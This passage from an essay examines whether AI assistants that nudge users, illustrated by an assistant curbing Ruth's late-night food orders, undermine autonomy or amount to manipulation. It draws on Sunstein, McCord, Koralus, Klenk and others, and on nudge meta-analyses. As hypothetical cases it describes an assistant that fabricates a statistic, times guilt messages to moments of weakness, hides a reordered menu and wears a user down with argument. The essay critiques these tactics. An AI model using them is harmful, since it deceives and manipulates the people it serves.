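Google lets users change their plans and view or delete the data they have shared. Corrections like these would help the indebted car buyer, who could tell the engine about her loans. But first she would have to realize that it had mistaken her for a biased buyer, which she could hardly tell from a label reading "Best For You". The dog walker supplied the missing fact, but it had no effect, and Evans found that getting the coach to adopt a more neutral tone could take several tries. Better software should retain corrections more reliably, but users would still have to think to make them.

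An assistant that steered people only when they regretted a choice would leave Jane alone with her cake, and would leave the indebted buyer alone as long as she stood by her decision. But regret also changes with time. Rizzo and Whitman cite studies by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan in which guilt about indulgence faded as people took a longer view, while regret about missed pleasures grew and eventually outweighed it. If the assistant asks Ruth at breakfast, she will say she regrets last night's noodles, but if it asks in ten years, she may regret the evenings she was too careful to enjoy. Steering can also create regret. If the assistant brings up her father's diabetes every morning, she may well start to feel bad about the noodles, and the assistant would then treat that feeling as permission to keep steering her.

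Better evidence comes from what people do about their own lapses. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who often drinks away much of his pay on the way home. The drinking alone doesn't show that he lacks self-control, but starting to take a route that avoids the bar, or asking his employer to pay him through the bank, would reveal a problem. They suggest offering people more such techniques and seeing who takes them up, much as Sugden would count the gamblers who press the panic button. By this test, Ruth gives the assistant better evidence than anything she has told it if she sets up the ten o'clock log-out herself and actively renews it every month. This doesn't fully solve Sugden's problem, because she might renew it after lunch but refuse to at 11:20.

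## The objection that steering weakens self-rule

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts which late orders Ruth will regret, moves the soup up the screen only on those nights, and she is grateful. Sugden, Rizzo and Whitman would have much less to object to. Other critics worry most about this case, because they think help that works can leave a person less able to run her own life.

Brendan McCord, founder of the Cosmos Institute, makes this argument in *Brave New Nudge* (2026), his reply to Sunstein's *Liberal AI*. He opens with someone like Ruth, who eats sensibly all day but overeats at 10 p.m., and a system that can tell whether she is hungry or bored. McCord thinks the greatest danger of such a system is its effectiveness.

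### Choosing as practice

Sunstein reads Mill's argument as resting on the idea that the chooser knows best. In reply, McCord points to a passage in *On Liberty* where Mill compares judgment to a muscle that grows only with use. If choosing also trains a person's judgment, there is still a reason to let her choose when AI knows more than she does.

McCord imagines a car buyer who accepts a choice engine's recommendation. She may get a better car than she would have found herself, but she hasn't weighed one feature against another or worked out what she wants. Doing this once hardly matters. But McCord expects that if she makes every important decision this way for ten years, she will lose the ability to judge. She would still be free to refuse any recommendation, a freedom Sunstein requires, but she would have little basis for refusing.

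McCord separates agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, which is deciding for yourself what to want. He argues that Sunstein's two tests, welfare and freedom of choice, both measure agency, so an engine could pass them while reducing autonomy.

He also argues that deference reinforces itself. Suppose the buyer makes a good choice 70 percent of the time on her own and the engine does so 80 percent of the time, so it is sensible for her to follow the engine. If she then gets out of practice and falls to 60 percent, the engine's advantage doubles from 10 points to 20, even though the engine has not improved. The argument depends on the factual claim that her judgment gets worse, because if it stays at 70 percent, she is just using a good tool.

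McCord's other main argument applies even if the person's judgment doesn't decline. To correct for bias, an engine has to determine what counts as bias. Its recommendations then shape what the person wants later, until her preferences and its recommendations reflect each other. McCord calls this "constitutional drift". If McCord is right, an engine that starts with a wrong estimate of a person's preferences could make the estimate accurate by changing her preferences. Her satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the engine had served her, which is a serious problem for a standard that asks whether people are better off "as judged by themselves".

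This argument is weaker against Ruth's assistant, because Ruth chose the goal. If a year of soup ends her craving for noodles, she has got what she asked for, as a smoker trying to quit does when he stops wanting cigarettes. Drift would be a real concern if the assistant extended her goal, first to weekend lunches and then to her bedtime, and each step felt to her like an improvement.

McCord adds that people who had trusted a good engine for years would be easy to manipulate with a bad one. If a delivery company bought Ruth's assistant, the company would benefit from her habit of accepting its suggestions. He also expects some people to be harmed more than others, because those used to deliberating would treat the engine as a source of information, while others would let it decide.

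### What a society stops learning

The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus shares McCord's distinction between agency and autonomy, and the Cosmos Institute helped fund his work. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that modern life demands more decisions than people can handle well. People may become ineffective if they refuse AI help, but if they accept it, they may end up with "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that guide them come from somewhere else.

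His argument against nudging at scale concerns whole societies as well as individuals. Markets and science improve because many people try things, see what happens and adjust. A nudge is built on somebody's model of the world, and people who follow the nudge get less of the experience that would show them when the model is out of date.

Koralus illustrates this with pensions. Until the 1990s, many American and European workers had employer pensions that required almost no planning, so it was reasonable to take what they were given. Then the system changed and they had to plan for themselves, which he thinks the old pensions had left them less able to do. Automatic enrollment gets them saving again, but it also lets them continue without thinking about it, so they may be unprepared for the next change too. The history is plausible, but Koralus offers no evidence that the old pensions made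 these workers worse planners.

Sunstein's remedy for badly targeted labels is to personalize them, but personalization makes nudges harder to challenge in public. Everyone can see a warning label on a soda bottle and argue about whether it should be there. If each person's assistant nudges her differently, people have no common experience to argue about.

Koralus also disputes Sunstein's claim that choice architecture is inevitable. He compares it to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, even though many old cities took shape without an overall plan. His objection is fair for customs and street markets, but it doesn't apply to a delivery app, because someone designed its screen.

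### A tutor instead of a nudge

Koralus wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student faces the important questions and doesn't mind if she reaches a different conclusion. By autonomy he means ownership of one's judgments. He argues that when a question from outside changes a person's mind, the new view can still be her own, because she uses her own judgment to answer the question.

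The tutor aims for what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if considering any of a suitable range of further questions wouldn't change it. The person doesn't have to consider them all, so a quick habit can qualify. One of his examples is a hurried customer who always orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and who would choose the same after long reflection. A banner announcing today's most popular dish makes him worry that he is missing out, so he abandons a habit that was serving him well and orders that dish instead.

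A tutor of this kind might ask Ruth in the afternoon whether she will have a proper dinner, how she felt after last week's orders, and what she would miss if she never ordered late again. Ruth might decide that noodles are worth it on Thursdays, when she gets home late from choir. The tutor would have done its job, although a system designed to reduce late orders would count that as a failure.

The choice of questions can itself steer Ruth. Koralus accepts that a tutor's opinions influence which questions they ask, and that a manipulator can use questions too. He therefore requires the system to seek the truth, and wants users to own and control their assistants, keep their conversations private, and be able to choose among competing products. Ruth would still find it hard to tell whether the assistant mentioned her father's diabetes because a thoughtful person would consider it or because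 mentioning it reduces orders.

Koralus hasn't tested such an assistant. As an early sign that it is feasible, he cites an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the researchers had instructed the AI to argue people out of those beliefs, so it was more like an advocate than a tutor who is content with either answer.

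### Boosts and self-nudges

Critics asked for something similar before AI assistants existed. In a review of Sunstein's work, quoted in The New Republic, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron wished to "be made a better chooser". The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff developed the idea in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017). A boost builds a person's skill at making decisions, while a nudge steers a particular decision. For example, a patient who learns to convert a medical test's error rates into numbers of people can use the method on any test, whatever she then decides.

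One way to tell a nudge from a boost is to remove the intervention. If the cafeteria director puts the cake back at the front, her customers will probably go back to eating it, but the patient keeps the method she learned. A boost also needs the person's cooperation, because she can't learn a skill while ignoring the lesson. It is therefore hard to boost people without their knowledge.

Ruth's assistant could help her notice that she orders mostly on days when she skips lunch, and teach her to make a specific plan, such as heating the soup before she opens the app. After a few weeks, the assistant could stop helping. If the plan had become her own, she would keep using it and could adapt it to online shopping.

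Samuli Reijula and Hertwig proposed another alternative in *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect* (2022). A self-nudge uses the same techniques as an ordinary nudge, but the person applies them to her own surroundings. Ruth could move the delivery app off her home screen, put the soup at the front of the fridge, and write her own reminder for ten o'clock. These changes would work on her inattention just as a company's would, but she would know what they were for and could undo them more easily than a precommitment. The assistant would explain which techniques tend to work and leave her to apply them.

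Both methods take more effort from Ruth than a nudge does, because she has to learn or rearrange something, and she may be too busy or tired to do that. A boost will also fail if she already knows what to do but doesn't do it at 11:20. And a company that earns money when people use its assistant has little reason to teach them to manage without it.

### Evidence that reliance weakens judgment

McCord's most striking evidence is an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school math students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). The students practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chat assistant, a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. Those with the ordinary assistant scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. The tutoring version raised practice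 scores by 127 percent, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI, so the hints avoided most of the harm but didn't clearly improve learning.

The other two studies McCord cites are less relevant because neither measured whether people had become worse at working alone. In one, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had sped them up. In the other, people who knew more about AI judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. Both suggest that people misjudge what AI does for them.

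Research on learning has grown quickly since then. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found just 20 papers with strong causal evidence. Students did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. The review's November update (AI Hub for Education, 2026) counted 52 such papers. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

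The economist David Deming reached a similar view after reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomized trials. The few good studies available in January 2026 showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November, Deming saw some cause for optimism (*The education of an AI skeptic*, 2026). Some of the enthusiasm for AI in schools rests on weaker work. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an audit found serious flaws in meta-analyses that had all favored AI.

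These results apply only partly to everyday choices. Bastani's students were failing to acquire a skill, while McCord mostly fears that adults will lose skills they already have. Math problems also have right answers that an exam can check, unlike Ruth's choice of whether to have noodles. And Ruth will usually have her assistant when she needs it, unless it breaks down or gets a new owner. The parallel is closest for people still learning to run their own lives, such as a student managing money for the first time. The school evidence therefore supports McCord's worry about "a generation raised on Choice Engines" more than a worry about Ruth.

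An experiment with defaults comes closer to steering. In *'Good Nudge Lullaby'*, de Haan and Linde asked people to pick the best of six options in a difficult task. According to NHH's *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), one group's default was the best option for 25 rounds, while the other group's was random. Then both groups got random defaults. People used to good defaults soon noticed that something had changed, and many stopped following the defaults, but as a group they still chose worse than the others. This is direct evidence that a reliable nudge can leave people too trusting when it stops being reliable. It doesn't show that they had lost any skill, since de Haan's explanation is that people find an option more attractive when they have chosen it before. The experiment also used a single artificial task, so it can't show what ten years of good recommendations would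 do.

### Delegation, spare attention and the case for mandates

People often hand over decisions to doctors, accountants and spouses. Sunstein (2014) points out that many would rather not choose their own health or retirement plan and might pay someone they trust to do it. Forcing them to choose would itself be paternalistic. If Ruth wants to stop thinking about dinner, someone who insists that she practice choosing it is overruling her. But Sunstein also grants, in an abstract of *Choosing Not to Choose*, that people may have a reason to choose actively, because they can learn and develop their own preferences and values. More than ten years before *Brave New Nudge*, he recognized the value McCord defends, though he treated it as one consideration among several.

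Delegating one decision can also free attention for another. In *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024) gave people 60 seconds a round to divide between sums with a default answer and a memory game without one. When the default was more often correct, people spent 26 percent less time on the sums but did 18 percent better on them, and they did 22 percent better on the memory game.

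In the quarter of participants with the least mental capacity to spare, 89 percent of the benefit came from the sums, the task with the default. In the quarter with the most, 3 percent did, and nearly all the rest came from playing the memory game better. This fits McCord's prediction that some people will use an engine to free themselves for other things while others mainly take its answers, although both groups benefited. Altmann and colleagues also warn that reminders and compulsory choices draw attention away from other tasks. Koralus's tutor would do the same, and an assistant that questioned Ruth about everything would soon exhaust her. She might do better to keep the choices she cares about and delegate the rest, as a reader commenting on McCord's essay suggested.

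Sunstein does not appear to have answered McCord directly. The abstract of his "Liberal AI" lecture at Oxford in May 2026 covers human error and the limits of what AI can do about chance, but not whether choosing trains judgment. His closest reply, to other critics, came ten years earlier in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016), which argued that people keep their agency as long as they keep their freedom to choose, and that a GPS promotes agency. McCord could accept this and still point out that a driver who always follows the GPS may never learn the streets. Most drivers wouldn't mind, so the dispute depends on whether deciding what to eat, buy or do for a living is more like finding a route, or is something a person has reason to do for herself.

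The philosopher Sarah Conly rejects McCord and Sunstein's shared premise that autonomy deserves special protection. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people reason badly about how to reach their own goals, and that respecting a choice has little value when the choice defeats what the chooser wants. She therefore supports laws that compel people for their own good, such as a ban on cigarettes, if the laws serve people's long-term goals, work, and do more good than harm. She thinks nudges manipulate people and still let many of them fail to reach their goals. Sunstein calls the book "superb", though he wants to keep more freedom of choice.

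Conly's approach might lead to a ban on restaurant deliveries after ten at night. The ban would give Ruth no practice in choosing, but it would at least be public, the same for everyone, and open to repeal, and it wouldn't require software to study her weak moments. It would also stop a nurse from ordering dinner at the end of a late shift, so it might well fail Conly's own test, that a law must do more good than harm.

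## What makes influence manipulative

Whether Conly is right that nudges manipulate people depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. In everyday speech, calling something manipulation is a criticism. Most philosophers still try to define manipulation before asking when it is wrong, because a definition like "wrongful influence" would not explain what makes the influence wrong.

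Their disagreements are easier to see in a single setting. To help Ruth stop ordering food late at night, her assistant could try any of five things:

- The requested reminder. Ruth has asked for a message at ten every night and chosen its words: "You sleep badly when you eat late."
- The reordered menu. When she opens the delivery app, it shows the soup in her fridge and a few light meals first. Everything else is further down, and nothing on the screen mentions that the assistant changed the order.
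- The guilt message. The assistant has worked out that Ruth is weakest at 11:20 on Thursdays. At that moment it asks whether she has forgotten what diabetes did to her father.
- The invented statistic. The assistant tells her that nine in ten people with her goal never order after ten. It has made up the figure.
- The long argument. Ruth says she wants noodles. The assistant replies with accurate points about sleep, money and blood sugar, answers everything she says, and is still going forty minutes later, when she gives up and goes to bed.

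### Four accounts of manipulation

One old idea is that manipulation gets around a person's reasoning. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch used this idea against nudges in 2010, in a passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They contrast a driver who wears her seat belt because the law forces her to with a person who brushes his teeth under the influence of a subliminal message. The driver has still chosen to wear her seat belt, though from a limited set of options. Hausman and Welch found shaping people's choices for their own benefit "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces people's control over their own evaluations.

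Sunstein (2015) turned a similar idea into a definition in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calling an action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Ten years later, in *Manipulation*, he doubted that any single definition would cover every case. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he defined manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. To demonstrate it, he told the interviewer that he had worked on the book for 15 years, that he would be terribly dispirited if people disliked it, and that he had two children and two dogs and didn't know how he would cope.

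The subliminal message is the best case for Sunstein's account, but a lot of innocent influence doesn't engage reflection either. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for an interview. One day's clothes are poor evidence of what a candidate is like, but it would be odd to call wearing a suit manipulative. Sunstein can exclude this case by stressing the word "sufficiently", but then he has to say how much reflection is enough.

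Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The person must be unaware of the influence and unable to notice it easily. Their account fits an app that learns when its users are tired and quietly changes what it shows them.

The view that manipulation must be hidden fits an open guilt trip less well. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may know exactly what he is doing and still cancel out of guilt. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would not be manipulating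 a buyer who noticed, and buyers who didn't notice would seem partly to blame for what he did to them.

Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, concerns the state of mind that an influence produces. In his view, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, though Klenk rejects it.

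Nagging is a standard counterexample to the view that manipulation works by tricking people into inappropriate beliefs or feelings. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times hasn't tricked her parents in this way. In a 2025 book, Noggle replied that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment. Doing so is also a mistake, so he could then say that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. But a father who buys the phone to stop the nagging may have judged correctly that the quiet was worth the money, in which case he made no mistake.

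Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show her any reasons to do so. He can still be manipulating her if he knows that she has good reasons, or even wants her to have them. Klenk's example is Zaire, who works in online marketing and sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears 30. She knows exactly how the advertisers are targeting her, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Her case is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, but Klenk's definition covers it because the advertisers care only about what sells.

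Klenk's definition is very broad. It covers parents who get young children to do things by methods that don't explain why, though he suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. It also makes whether someone is manipulating depend entirely on their attitude. A salesman who reads out an honest and informative script, but would have read out a misleading one just as readily, counts as a manipulator even though his customer hears only good reasons.

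### The five cases compared

The table applies these philosophers' definitions to Ruth's case, which none of them wrote about. "Yes" means the influence is manipulative under that definition.

| Case | Too little reflection | Hidden exploitation of a weakness | Faulty belief, emotion or attention | Carelessness about showing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested reminder | No | No | No | No, if its purpose is to recall her reason |
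| Reordered menu | Arguably | Yes, if she couldn't easily notice the influence | Probably not | Yes, if the designers cared only about what works |
| Guilt message | Yes | The timing is hidden, but the guilt isn't | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes |
| Invented statistic | Yes, as trickery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long argument | Not at first, but perhaps once she is exhausted | No | No, on the 1996 version | It depends on why the assistant keeps going |

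Only the invented statistic is manipulative on every account. But if Ruth reflected on the figure at length, it would be hard to explain what was wrong using Sunstein's 2015 definition. Including trickery in the definition solves this problem.

Whether the guilt message is manipulative depends partly on the facts. If Ruth's father had the kind of diabetes that runs in families, some concern about her diet is reasonable, so Noggle would have to ask whether the message makes her feel worse than she should about eating a bowl of noodles. For Susser and his colleagues, only the choice of when to send the message is hidden, since Ruth can read the words herself. The assistant could tell her that it chose the time when she was weakest, but whether the message would still work is an empirical question.

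The system may also have tried many messages and kept the one that worked, without anyone deciding to use guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out several ways to judge this. One could say that manipulation requires no intention, that software without intentions can't manipulate, or that such software manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame designers who took too little care over the methods their system might find.

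Klenk's account has the least difficulty here. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, which presents a later version of it, uses the example of YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system picks whatever serves its objective, regardless of whether that shows viewers a reason to watch. By this standard, an assistant trained only to reduce late orders is manipulative even when the message it picks happens to be a sound argument. That seems too harsh a judgment of the message, but about right as a criticism of the assistant's design.

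The long argument is difficult for the opposite reason, because each part of it is what critics of nudging ask for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome exerts excessive influence but doesn't seem to be manipulating the listener. Other philosophers it discusses might disagree. Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulators can wear down people's resistance until those people form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count some pressure short of coercion as manipulation. In their example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, though unconvinced, takes it because refusing would be awkward.

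Whether Ruth is like that patient depends on why she stopped arguing. If she still finds the argument convincing the next morning, the assistant persuaded her. If she only wanted the conversation to end, the assistant wore her down, even if its facts were accurate.

### Do nudges give people reasons?

The accounts disagree most about the menu, which is also the case most like an ordinary nudge. A defender can say that the app has to show something first, as Thaler and Sunstein say of the cafeteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. One passenger, on his way to a job interview, deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. The example shows that inevitability alone doesn't justify a nudge, though not that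 putting soup first is comparably wrong.

The philosopher Neil Levy offers a better defense in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He thinks critics and defenders of nudges both wrongly assume that nudges bypass reasoning. In his view, well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that respond to that kind of reason. For example, a customer might sensibly take a dish's prominent display as a recommendation. If Levy is right, refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from them.

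Defaults are the hardest nudges to defend in this way. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes two ways to get a friend to save more for retirement. You could give her a reason, by working out with her what compound interest would do if she saved a little more each month. Or you could change the default on her form and rely on the common tendency to accept whatever is already there.

Levy's defense could still cover some defaults. An employee may assume that her employer chose the default because it suits most of the staff, which gives her a modest reason to keep it. Telling employees that a coin toss had set the default would test whether they had treated it as advice. Those who had should then ignore it, while those who had never got round to the form would still keep it. De Haan and Linde ran a similar experiment, and the many people who stopped following the defaults once they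 became random had probably been treating them as advice.

In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), Hausman also observes that these nudges try to correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that cause those flaws. If inertia keeps an employee out of a savings plan, and then keeps her in it once the default changes, it is hard to see why only the second case should count as responding to a reason.

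If nudges can give people reasons, they can also give them bad ones. If the delivery app normally lists its most popular dishes first, Ruth may see light meals at the top and wrongly conclude that they are popular tonight. The menu would then count as manipulative on Noggle's account too. A line at the top reading "Here because you wanted to stop ordering late" would give her the real reason.

### Does a good end change the verdict?

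Suppose the guilt message works, and a year later Ruth is glad of it. None of the four accounts mentions whose interests the influence serves, so her gratitude doesn't change whether the message counts as manipulation under them. Barnhill's definition resembles Noggle's, but adds that the faulty belief, desire or emotion must be of a kind that is typically against the person's interests, or is likely to be against them in the person's situation. Under Barnhill's definition, a guilt message of a kind that reliably helped people would not be manipulation.

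A more common view is that manipulation is sometimes justified. Sunstein writes that "a manipulative act might be good", and gives the example of someone who manipulates a spouse to reduce serious risks to her health. Many philosophers call manipulation *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. An interrogator might be right to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but he should still use an honest method if one would work as well. This makes manipulation hard to justify for Ruth's assistant, which could nearly always send the plain reminder instead. If the reminder fails and she has noodles, the harm is also much smaller than in the bomb case.

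Defenders of AI steering might go further and claim that influence toward a person's own goal can't be manipulation. They could argue that a manipulator replaces someone else's will with his own, whereas the assistant is carrying out Ruth's. At least one definition, proposed by the political theorist Robert Goodin in 1980, supports them. It counts influence as manipulative only if it is both deceptive and contrary to the "putative will" of the person influenced. The invented statistic is deceptive, but Ruth wants to stop ordering, so by Goodin's definition it isn't manipulation.

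That is hard to believe. If Ruth found out that the figure was false, she could be angry with the assistant for the means it used and still want to stop ordering late.

In a more serious example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may well be right to do so, but a non-manipulative way of helping her would have been better. If so, something was wrong with the tactic even though it served a decision she had made for herself. One could reply that the tactic reduced her autonomy briefly but increased it overall, which would explain why it was both regrettable and justified.

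Massimo Renzo gives a different explanation, which applies well to Ruth. Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal still imposes an end on you, namely reaching that goal. The manipulator doesn't treat you as free to decide whether or how to pursue it. At 11:20 on a Thursday, Ruth may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided to make an exception that night. A reminder lets her say which, but an invented statistic interferes with her decision in either case.

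It still matters that the goal is Ruth's. Manipulators usually serve themselves, and an assistant that steers her toward her own goal at least avoids that fault. Her goal also makes some honest messages possible, such as "You wanted to stop," which is true and relevant for Ruth but would be neither for Sugden's Jane. And if Ruth had agreed in advance to a particular method, she would have less reason to complain when the assistant used it.

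### Attempts at design rules

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, made an early attempt at an approach developers could use while philosophers still disagreed. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Susser was a co-author. They distinguished between harm that results from the outcome of persuasion and harm done by the process. An example of the first is a system that uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which she develops an eating disorder. They concentrated on the process because outcomes vary so much from person to person that they are hard to foresee.

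They defined output as manipulative if it is likely to influence people's behavior, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and in their scheme the process itself does no harm. They acknowledged that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about her body in the same session.

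El-Sayed and colleagues then ranked the mechanisms of persuasion by risk, though they called the order "not an exact science". They rated deception, guilt appeals, fearmongering, pressure to conform and similar strategies as high risk. They placed defaults, framing and cherry-picked facts lower, and personalization last. On this ranking, Ruth's invented statistic and guilt message are much riskier than the menu, and the long argument passes because its facts are accurate.

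Personalization ranks low because there is nothing wrong with choosing the good reasons that matter most to a particular person. But El-Sayed and colleagues warn that it can make manipulation more effective, as the timing of Ruth's guilt message does. One safeguard they suggest is having a language model check text for manipulation. A model given only the words of Ruth's message would miss why they arrived at 11:20.

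*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) sets out six principles for distinguishing acceptable nudges from manipulation by a chatbot that helps stroke survivors keep up their treatment at home. Under each principle, it pairs an acceptable nudge with a manipulative message.

| Principle | Nudge | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting autonomy | An offer to start hand exercises now or later | A warning that recovery will fail unless the patient starts now |
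| Transparency | A prompt to exercise that mentions the patient's rehabilitation plan | An instruction to exercise, with no explanation |
| Truthfulness | A statement that today's questionnaire will help track recovery | An invented claim that 90 percent of similar patients never skip their exercises |
| Proportionality | A statement that medication supports recovery | A promise that medication will prevent another stroke |
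| Considering vulnerabilities | A suggestion of shorter exercises if the patient is tired | A message that skipping exercises means failing one's family |
| Alignment with user goals | A reminder of the patient's own goal of walking daily | An order to walk 10,000 steps a day |

The examples come from researchers in design and law who were studying, among other things, how to keep such a chatbot from violating the European Union's ban on manipulative AI. They didn't test the messages on patients.

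The invented percentage and the appeal to family guilt are manipulative on most accounts. Other examples are less clearly manipulative. Telling a patient to do her exercises without saying why is brusque, but it neither deceives her nor exploits a weakness, and perhaps only Klenk would call it manipulation. Ordering her to walk 10,000 steps ignores what she wants, which is a different fault. A good chatbot should avoid both, so a designer may not need to distinguish them from manipulation, but the distinction would matter if a regulator treated every message in the right-hand column as equally serious.

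The table also suggests that influence can be manipulative even when it serves a person's own goal, because fitting the patient's goal is only one of its six principles. For example, the message "You wanted to walk every day, and you are letting your family down" fits the patient's goal but exploits her guilt.

None of the six principles clearly rules out the long argument. Its facts are true, it serves Ruth's goal, and she could have closed the app at any time. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, comes closer by proposing a separate safeguard for each of three kinds of manipulation. Transparency is meant to prevent trickery, help that strengthens the user's own deliberation is meant to keep the system from bypassing it, and a right to refuse or override the system is meant to prevent pressure. But Ruth had the right to refuse for all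 forty minutes. It would help her more if the assistant had to drop the subject for the night once she had heard its reasons and said no.

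## How strongly nudges and AI advisers change choices

The objections to steering matter more if it changes what people do. A stronger influence is harder to resist and can do more good or more harm, depending on what it steers people toward.

An influence can be strong without being hard to resist. A text message might get nearly all forgetful heart patients to take their pills, even though any of them could ignore it. A small average effect can also mislead. If a message leads one more person in a hundred to skip a late order, it may have nudged everyone very slightly or worked powerfully on a few unusually vulnerable people.

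### The dispute over ordinary nudges

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudging and reported an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between the nudged and un-nudged groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. If the behavior follows a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means the average nudged person does more of what the nudge encourages than 67 percent of people who weren't nudged.

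Two groups soon replied that publication bias had inflated the average. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a nudge that works than one that fails, so published studies overstate how well nudges work. After correcting for this, Szászi and colleagues got an average of −0.01. Maier and colleagues got 0.04, which would reduce the 67 percent to about 52. The Behavioral Scientist's *Bad News For Nudges* called the letter from Maier's group "a bomb", but quoted the group's concession that some nudges might still be effective.

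Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. A bell curve centered near zero contains about as many nudges that backfire as nudges that work. Since 91 percent of the estimates were positive, the corrections imply that researchers left most of the backfiring nudges unpublished. The published results also fit another explanation, that few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and some do a lot.

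Replication Index also reports that, even in the critics' models, the nudges with positive effects average d = 0.26 or d = 0.44. These averages would help a designer only if she knew in advance that her nudge would have a positive effect, because the positive half of a bell curve has a positive average even when the whole curve is centered on zero.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn think the average is meaningless with or without a correction. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two of the categories Mertens and colleagues had used. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served some customers pasta portions 50% larger than usual, and they ate more. One of that study's researchers told them, "There was no nudging involved in the study." The largest effect of a reminder came from an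 experiment that sent teenagers texts about bedtime. The texts had no significant effect across all 46 teenagers, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white teenagers, who slept longer.

Simmons and his coauthors point out that some nudges have large effects, such as making people organ donors by default. The average effect could be zero only if other nudges backfired badly enough to cancel these out, which they find implausible.

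DellaVigna and Linos, in *RCTs to scale*, avoided publication bias by using the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioral ideas for federal and local government. Most of these results had not been published. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, an 8 percent increase. This implies that about 17.5 percent would have done it without a nudge.

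Nudges in academic journals had raised the share by an average of 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4, or about five points, to selective publication, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Simmons and his coauthors also distrust the 8.7 figure, for similar reasons, in *Meaningless Means #2* (2022). The 1.4 figure doesn't depend on it and is probably the best guide to what a typical government letter or reminder achieves. At that rate, a government that writes to ten million people would change what 140,000 of them do, which may be well worth the postage. An assistant that made Ruth 1.4 points less likely to order late on any given night would prevent about five late orders a year.

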